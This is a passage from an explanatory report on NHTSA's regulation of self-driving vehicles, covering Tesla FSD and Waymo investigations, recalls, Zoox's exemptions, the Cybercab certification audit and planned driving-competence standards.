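NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine known crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they needed to intervene. Drivers can often see fog or dust, but they can't necessarily tell what the cameras have missed. To justify a recall, the agency will need to show that this risk is unreasonable, and nine crashes among 3.2 million cars may not sound like many. The mileage and test data should help settle whether the risk meets that standard.

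Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a recall or closed the case since. If the analysis takes the usual 18 months, it will run until September 2027.

### Full Self-Driving at red lights

A second FSD case concerns how the software drives when its cameras have a clear view. On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of traffic violations with FSD engaged, covering about 2.9 million cars. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (NHTSA, 2025) cites 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people.

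Most reports described cars running red lights or moving into oncoming lanes. In six of the crashes, a Tesla ran a red light and collided with other vehicles. In at least some of these, FSD appeared to stop properly, then drive into the intersection while the light was still red. Several incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there.

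The driver of a Level 2 car is legally responsible for obeying traffic lights. NHTSA is therefore asking whether FSD gives drivers enough warning to supervise it. A driver who sees the car stop at a red light has little reason to expect it to start again before the light changes, and may have only a moment to react when it does.

Tesla did not immediately comment when the case opened, but it released an FSD update that week, as Carrier Management reported. By December, NHTSA had 80 complaints and reports, according to its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The agency gave Tesla until 19 January 2026 to answer detailed questions about them.

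Tesla asked for more time, saying that three large requests in short succession were "unduly burdensome" and that it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day (NHTSA, 2026). The agency extended the deadline to 23 February, and then to 9 March for crash data that included video (Electrek, 2026). In a further extension, it gave Tesla until 17 April to finish its account of individual crashes (NHTSA, 2026).

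The workload may justify some of this delay. But Tesla kept FSD on the road throughout, and some of the postponed answers were about whether an attentive driver could have prevented each crash. More than a year after opening the case, NHTSA does not appear to have upgraded or closed it.

### Waymo and school buses

In September 2025, a driverless Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. It then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued past the other side.

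NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October based on that one news report (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had probably already happened. The school district in Austin, Texas, later documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop operating while students were traveling to and from school.

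Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would suspend service and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December but refused to suspend service, saying its recent software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Waymo explained the fault in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed not to block priority vehicles, including buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a robotaxi waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus and drove it on to clear the path, overriding the more important rule to stay still.

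The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo updated all of them between 5 and 17 November, before it filed the recall. It knew of 12 related citations, all from before the update was complete, and no collisions. The company appeared to have found and corrected the fault within two months of the first known incident.

But robotaxis kept passing school buses. The NTSB is investigating incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, among others. On 6 November NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA will examine what caused the incidents. The update may have failed to correct the original fault, or the software may have had other faults that the recall did not cover.

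Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a citation requires someone to record the violation and the authorities to act on it, and schools were closed for much of the summer. The reply also suggests that citations continued for months after the November update. Austin's request to keep the robotaxis off the road at school travel times now looks more reasonable.

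### Other robotaxi cases

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child, who had run out from behind a double-parked SUV, suffered minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day, and the agency opened a preliminary evaluation five days later. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), investigators are asking whether the car was cautious enough given the time and place. It might have been going too fast for a street full of children and parked cars, even if it could not have stopped once the child appeared.

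Waymo also issued two recalls in 2026 for roads that its vehicles should not have entered. In the first, vehicles could slow down but still drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. According to NHTSA, Waymo added weather restrictions and updated its maps by 20 April while it worked on a permanent remedy. In the second, vehicles could enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed. NHTSA recorded that Waymo restricted freeway driving in the meantime. A company that owns its whole fleet can keep the vehicles away from a known danger before it fixes the software.

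NHTSA can also raise a concern without opening a case, as Morrison did in July 2026 with a letter about first responders. A letter can prompt companies to act sooner than a formal investigation would, but to force a recall, the agency would still have to investigate and prove a defect.

### Staff cuts and Musk's role in government

NHTSA lost about a quarter of its workforce in the staff cuts of 2025. Early that year, Elon Musk was helping to lead the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal workforce while the agency was investigating his company, Tesla. This was a serious conflict of interest, whether or not he influenced any particular case.

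Some critics doubted that the agency would be tough on Tesla. When it looked into traffic violations by the company's new robotaxis in Austin that June, the technology blog Techdirt put "investigates" in quotation marks in its headline, *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025).

NHTSA kept investigating Tesla after the cuts began. It opened the audit of late crash reports and the red-light case, and it upgraded the visibility case. The defects office also had some continuity, as Topka approved closing the Autopilot investigation in 2024 and was still approving new cases in October 2026.

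The cuts may have slowed the work, since investigators have to review thousands of records and test complex software. But the effect of the cuts is hard to separate from that of Tesla's requests for more time, and the Autopilot recall query had already been open for almost nine months when Trump took office.

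## Deciding which driverless vehicles may be sold

The federal standards determine which vehicles can go on sale, whereas defect investigations deal with vehicles already on the road. The standards are poorly suited to driverless vehicles because many were written on the assumption that a human is driving, and none includes a test of how well a vehicle drives.

Under Morrison, the agency is trying to remove the outdated requirements and to write a test of driving, and it has made much more progress on the first.

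### Removing the brake pedal

The braking standard, FMVSS 135, regulates both equipment and performance. It states that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control" (quoted in Rivers, 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*), and it sets stopping distances. In the main test, a car traveling at 100 km/h (62 mph) must stop within 70 meters (230 feet).

In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive. These vehicles would still have to meet the existing stopping distances. Automated vehicles with manual controls would still need a pedal, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles* (2026). Morrison argues that a pedal in a driverless vehicle could be dangerous because a passenger might misuse it.

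Even this modest change requires a new test procedure, because without a pedal, the tester needs another way to command the brakes. The new test would show that the vehicle can stop on command, but not that its software will brake when it should.

NHTSA plans similar changes to other standards. The table shows where they stood at the end of July 2026.

| Standard | What NHTSA wants to change | Stage |
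|---|---|---|
| 102 | Display showing the selected gear | Proposed |
| 103 and 104 | Windshield defrosting and wiping for a driver's view | Proposed |
| 110 | Tire and loading label at the driver's door | Proposed |
| 135 | Foot or hand control for the brakes | Proposed |
| 101 | Controls and warning lights | Planned |
| 108 | Manual lighting controls, such as turn signal stalks | Planned |
| 111 | Mirrors and rearview displays | Planned |
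| 126 | References to the driver and steering wheel in stability control | Planned |
| 201 and 208 | Sun visors and warning labels | Planned |

Some of these changes are harder than they look. A light that warns of a faulty air bag could still be useful without a driver, because a passenger could use it to decide whether to ride. No standard requires a steering wheel outright, but some rules refer to one indirectly, Morrison said in an interview in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The stability control test, for example, specifies the angle of the steering wheel.

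In September, NHTSA said it had begun work on eight rules and hoped to finish them "in the coming months". It does not appear to have finalized any of them.

The legal requirement for objective tests slows this work. Morrison says a manufacturer must be able to tell for certain whether its vehicle passes. Europe's approval system can use vaguer standards because a regulator can settle doubtful cases before a vehicle goes on sale.

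### Exemptions and Zoox

Until the standards change, a company can apply for a Part 555 exemption. For a vehicle like Zoox's, NHTSA must find that the exemption is in the public interest and that the vehicle is at least as safe overall as one that meets every standard. A vehicle can therefore lack a required feature if the rest of its design makes up for it.

The law caps these exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer. A House bill introduced in 2026, the SELF DRIVE Act, would raise the cap to 90,000, but the 2,500 cap still applied in September. Morrison is unenthusiastic about exemptions as a long-term solution, and said in March that "reliance upon the generosity of a regulator is a poor business model."

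Zoox, which Amazon owns, was the first company to get such an exemption for a purpose-built passenger robotaxi. Its vehicle has no manual controls or mirrors, can drive in either direction, and seats its passengers facing one another.

Zoox certified the vehicle in June 2022 without asking for an exemption, and NHTSA demanded an explanation that September. The agency opened an audit query in March 2023, inspected two vehicles and reported "multiple apparent noncompliances" in December 2024, according to the closing summary from NHTSA (2025). Zoox still defended its reading of the rules but asked for an exemption in June 2025.

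On 4 August 2025 NHTSA granted a demonstration exemption, which comes from a different part of the law, and closed the audit. Until that April, the agency had reserved its program of such exemptions for imported vehicles. The permission letter from NHTSA (2025) set strict conditions:

- Zoox could not keep revenue from fares.
- It could run no more than 50 vehicles at a time until it had submitted a month of data and met with the agency.
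- It had to keep the vehicles off roads with speed limits above 25 mph in San Francisco, 40 mph in Foster City and 45 mph in the Las Vegas area.
- A trained remote assistant had to be ready at all times to make each vehicle stop or pull over.
- The vehicles could not drive in heavy rain, snow, thick fog or winds above 25 mph.
- Zoox had to report crashes within one business day and file monthly reports on mileage, hard braking and system failures.

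The mileage reports give NHTSA something that its standing crash-reporting order does not, a way to calculate how often the vehicles crash.

NHTSA granted the commercial exemption on 30 July 2026, after a public comment period that began in March. The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and covers parts of eight standards, including those on brakes, mirrors, lighting, windows and crash protection, according to NHTSA's notice (2026). InsideEVs reported that Zoox can deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year and charge for rides, but still needs state permits to do so in California.

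The exemption also introduced what NHTSA calls an "operational authorization", which sets the conditions in which the vehicles may operate, based on what Zoox's software can currently do. NHTSA can expand or change the authorization as the software develops, without reconsidering the whole exemption.

This gives NHTSA advance control over how an ADS is used, which it normally lacks, but only because Zoox's vehicle fails some equipment standards. If Zoox put the same software in a car with a steering wheel and pedals, it would need no operational authorization. Federal oversight is therefore closest for companies with unusual vehicles, whose software may or may not be the riskiest.

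NHTSA has also made exemptions easier to get. Under an interim rule, it can now exempt vehicles that a company built before an exemption took effect, if they are substantially the same as the vehicles the exemption covers. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* also announced new guidance for applicants and a review of an application from Robomart, which makes a small delivery vehicle with no room for people. NHTSA exempted a similar vehicle, made by Nuro, in 2020.

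### Tesla's Cybercab

Zoox abandoned self-certification, but Tesla has used it for the two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla certified that the vehicle meets all applicable standards and did not seek an exemption. Commercial service began in Austin on 3 September 2026. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit query, AQ26002, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)).

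If Tesla's certification stands, the 2,500 cap will not apply to it. That would be a large advantage over Zoox, because Elon Musk wants to build millions of Cybercabs (Axios, *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken*, 2026).

The dispute is likely to depend on the meaning of "applicable". Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, expects Tesla to argue that rules for human-driven vehicles do not apply to a car with no driver. Tesla has not published its reasoning, but Zoox (2022) made a similar argument in its reply to NHTSA. Zoox pointed out that the Vehicle Safety Act defines a standard as a minimum level of performance, and that NHTSA must consider whether a standard is appropriate for the type of vehicle.

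Zoox also cited cases in which NHTSA had read old wording flexibly. In 2016, for example, the agency accepted a system in which the car applied the brake itself, even though the rule required the brake "to be depressed." In 2020 it said a company could certify a vehicle even if the agency could not run the exact test on it. By this reasoning, a rule meant to ensure that cars can stop should not exclude a car that stops well without a pedal.

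That is a sensible account of what the braking rule should require, but it fits the current text less well. The sentence about a foot control describes equipment, so permission to use a different test does not remove that requirement. NHTSA's proposal to delete the requirement also implies that it still applies. Zoox's *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) acknowledged the agency's position that driverless vehicles need certain hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors.

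Zoox did identify some ambiguity, because NHTSA had accepted that a driver's seat and at least some manual controls were unnecessary. Outlook Business reports that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety sees no "reasonable interpretation" under which the Cybercab complies. He seems to be right, at least about the brake pedal.

Tesla may have another defense. NHTSA asked whether the company had used temporary controls to certify the car. If Tesla fitted a pedal for the tests and then removed it, the company could argue that the car had met the standard. But Rivers notes that removing the pedal might break a separate rule against disabling required safety equipment.

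These questions came in a Special Order of 10 September, signed by Simshauser, with 21 requests that Tesla had to answer under oath. NHTSA also asked about the car's top speed, where it could operate, and whether passengers could move it using the touchscreen. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. The public version of its reply is one sentence declaring the entire file confidential. In the published version of Zoox's 2022 reply, many technical details are hidden but most of the legal argument is readable.

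Tesla's engineering chief, Lars Moravy, had described "a great relationship" with Morrison on a recent earnings call. NHTSA opened the audit quickly, which suggests that this relationship has not led to lenient treatment. The agency does not appear to have announced a finding, and the Cybercab remains in service. The Zoox audit lasted 29 months, and if this one takes as long, the new standards could arrive before it ends.

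New standards would make future Cybercabs easier to certify but would not make the earlier certificates accurate. Under the interim rule, Tesla could still apply for an exemption for the cars it has already built, but it would then have to accept the cap. If NHTSA waits for the rules to change, it will reward Tesla for ignoring a process that the agency pressed Zoox to follow.

### A driving test for software

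Resolving the questions about the Cybercab's certification would not show how well it drives, because a car could meet every current standard and still speed. The petition about speeding in school zones covers Cybercabs as well as Tesla's Model Y robotaxis.

In March 2026 Morrison announced that NHTSA was working toward minimum standards for ADS competence. He said no government had yet written driving requirements objective enough for US law. The agency plans to ask the public which "behavioral competencies" an ADS should have and how to measure them. It has also invited companies to help develop tests at its research center in Ohio.

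Waymo's failures around school buses show what such a test might involve. NHTSA would have to specify the road layout, the robotaxi's approach speed, the weather and the moment when the bus puts out its stop arm. It would also have to decide what to measure, such as how far from the bus the robotaxi stops and whether it stays still until the arm folds back. Because driving software may not behave the same way every time, NHTSA would need to set the number of runs and a pass mark. Another laboratory should be able to repeat the test and get the same result.

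A company could tune its software to pass a published scenario this precise, and the vehicle might still fail when a child steps out from a different place. NHTSA could vary the scenario, but then manufacturers would find it harder to predict whether they would pass. A test track may also not represent the conditions that many robotaxis are designed for, because they work only in areas their companies have mapped.

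Software updates can also make a test result out of date. Waymo traced its school bus fault to a release in August 2025, so a robotaxi that passed a test in July could have failed it in September. A useful standard would have to specify which updates require a new test.

NHTSA is funding a consortium called ASCEND (the agency also writes "A2SCEND") to help with this work. SAE will run the three-year, $5 million consortium of industry and safety experts. It aims to develop competence standards within its first year, by about summer 2027. It may also study indirect signs of risk that could reveal poor driving before a crash.

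Morrison wants NHTSA's binding requirements to be final before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. That is less than three years after he announced the project, and an average rule takes seven. A standard covering a few well-defined maneuvers seems achievable in that time, but a general test of safe driving does not. The agency also needs companies' data and expertise to write the test, so it will have to keep them from setting a pass mark that suits them.

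NHTSA is also replacing its voluntary guidance from 2017, chapter by chapter. The draft chapters cover subjects such as emergency responders, crash protection and what a vehicle should do after a crash. They also cover remote assistance, which can range from a person answering a yes-or-no question for the software to driving the vehicle from elsewhere. Guidance can address these matters sooner than a standard can, but companies don't have to follow it.

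### From AV STEP to the national strategy

The Biden administration's main proposal was AV STEP, the voluntary oversight program that NHTSA put forward in January 2025. It would also have opened demonstration exemptions to US-built vehicles. NHTSA does not appear to have finalized the program, but the Trump administration quickly adopted the exemption change.

NHTSA's April 2025 framework aims to keep current operations safe, remove unnecessary rules and help companies deploy vehicles commercially. It also loosened crash reporting. NHTSA began deciding US manufacturers' applications for demonstration exemptions one at a time instead of waiting for a new regulation. The first application it granted was Zoox's.

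AV STEP would have relied on companies to volunteer, and those with the weakest safety records could have stayed out. Zoox's operational authorization is binding but covers only one company. Neither approach requires every robotaxi company to show that its software drives safely before deployment.

The national strategy came out on 3 September 2026, the day the Cybercab entered service. Its four objectives are safety, predictable regulation, American innovation, and easier travel between states. It includes the planned competence standards. The U.S. Department of Transportation says in *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* that the strategy follows "years of AV policy inaction" under Biden.

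This charge is partly fair, since NHTSA published AV STEP only five days before Biden left office. But during his term the agency also issued a crash-reporting order in 2021, updated crash protection rules for vehicles without manual controls in 2022, and challenged Zoox's certification. The current administration has done more to change the standards, though most of its changes are still proposals.

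### How fast to move

The main argument for faster deployment is that it could save lives. Morrison notes that speeding and distracted, tired or drunk driving contribute to tens of thousands of deaths a year, and an ADS does not drink or get tired. But software also makes mistakes, as the school bus cases show, so the benefit depends on how often a particular system crashes compared with human drivers. NHTSA's public crash reports aren't enough to make that comparison without data on miles driven.

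Supporters also point out that robotaxis could give much more independence to people who cannot drive, including many older and disabled people. But ordinary cars with an ADS can already provide some of that independence, so this is a stronger argument for allowing robotaxis than for removing their steering wheels.

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy gives a third reason, competition with China. When NHTSA announced Zoox's demonstration exemption, he said that "America – not China" would drive the future of self-driving cars. Long waits for permission could well push investment elsewhere, but a serious crash could also set the industry back, as Cruise's crash set back its robotaxi business.

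Critics of the planned changes say NHTSA should not waive its rules until companies prove that their vehicles are safe, according to a Reuters report carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). The agency can reply that a brake pedal protects nobody when no one is sitting behind it, and that its proposal would not change the required stopping distances. That reply is convincing about the pedal. Manual controls can still be useful when the software fails and someone has to move the vehicle, but NHTSA can deal with that separately, as it did when it required Zoox to have staff available to take control of a stranded robotaxi.

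The order of the changes is a bigger concern. NHTSA says individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once it has updated the equipment standards. Companies could then sell purpose-built robotaxis without a cap or an operational authorization, possibly years before a competence standard takes effect. The agency could still investigate defects and force recalls, but it would have given up its only way to set conditions before these vehicles reach the road. It could avoid this by keeping some form of operational authorization until the competence standard is ready, though it might need new powers from Congress to impose one on vehicles that meet every existing standard.
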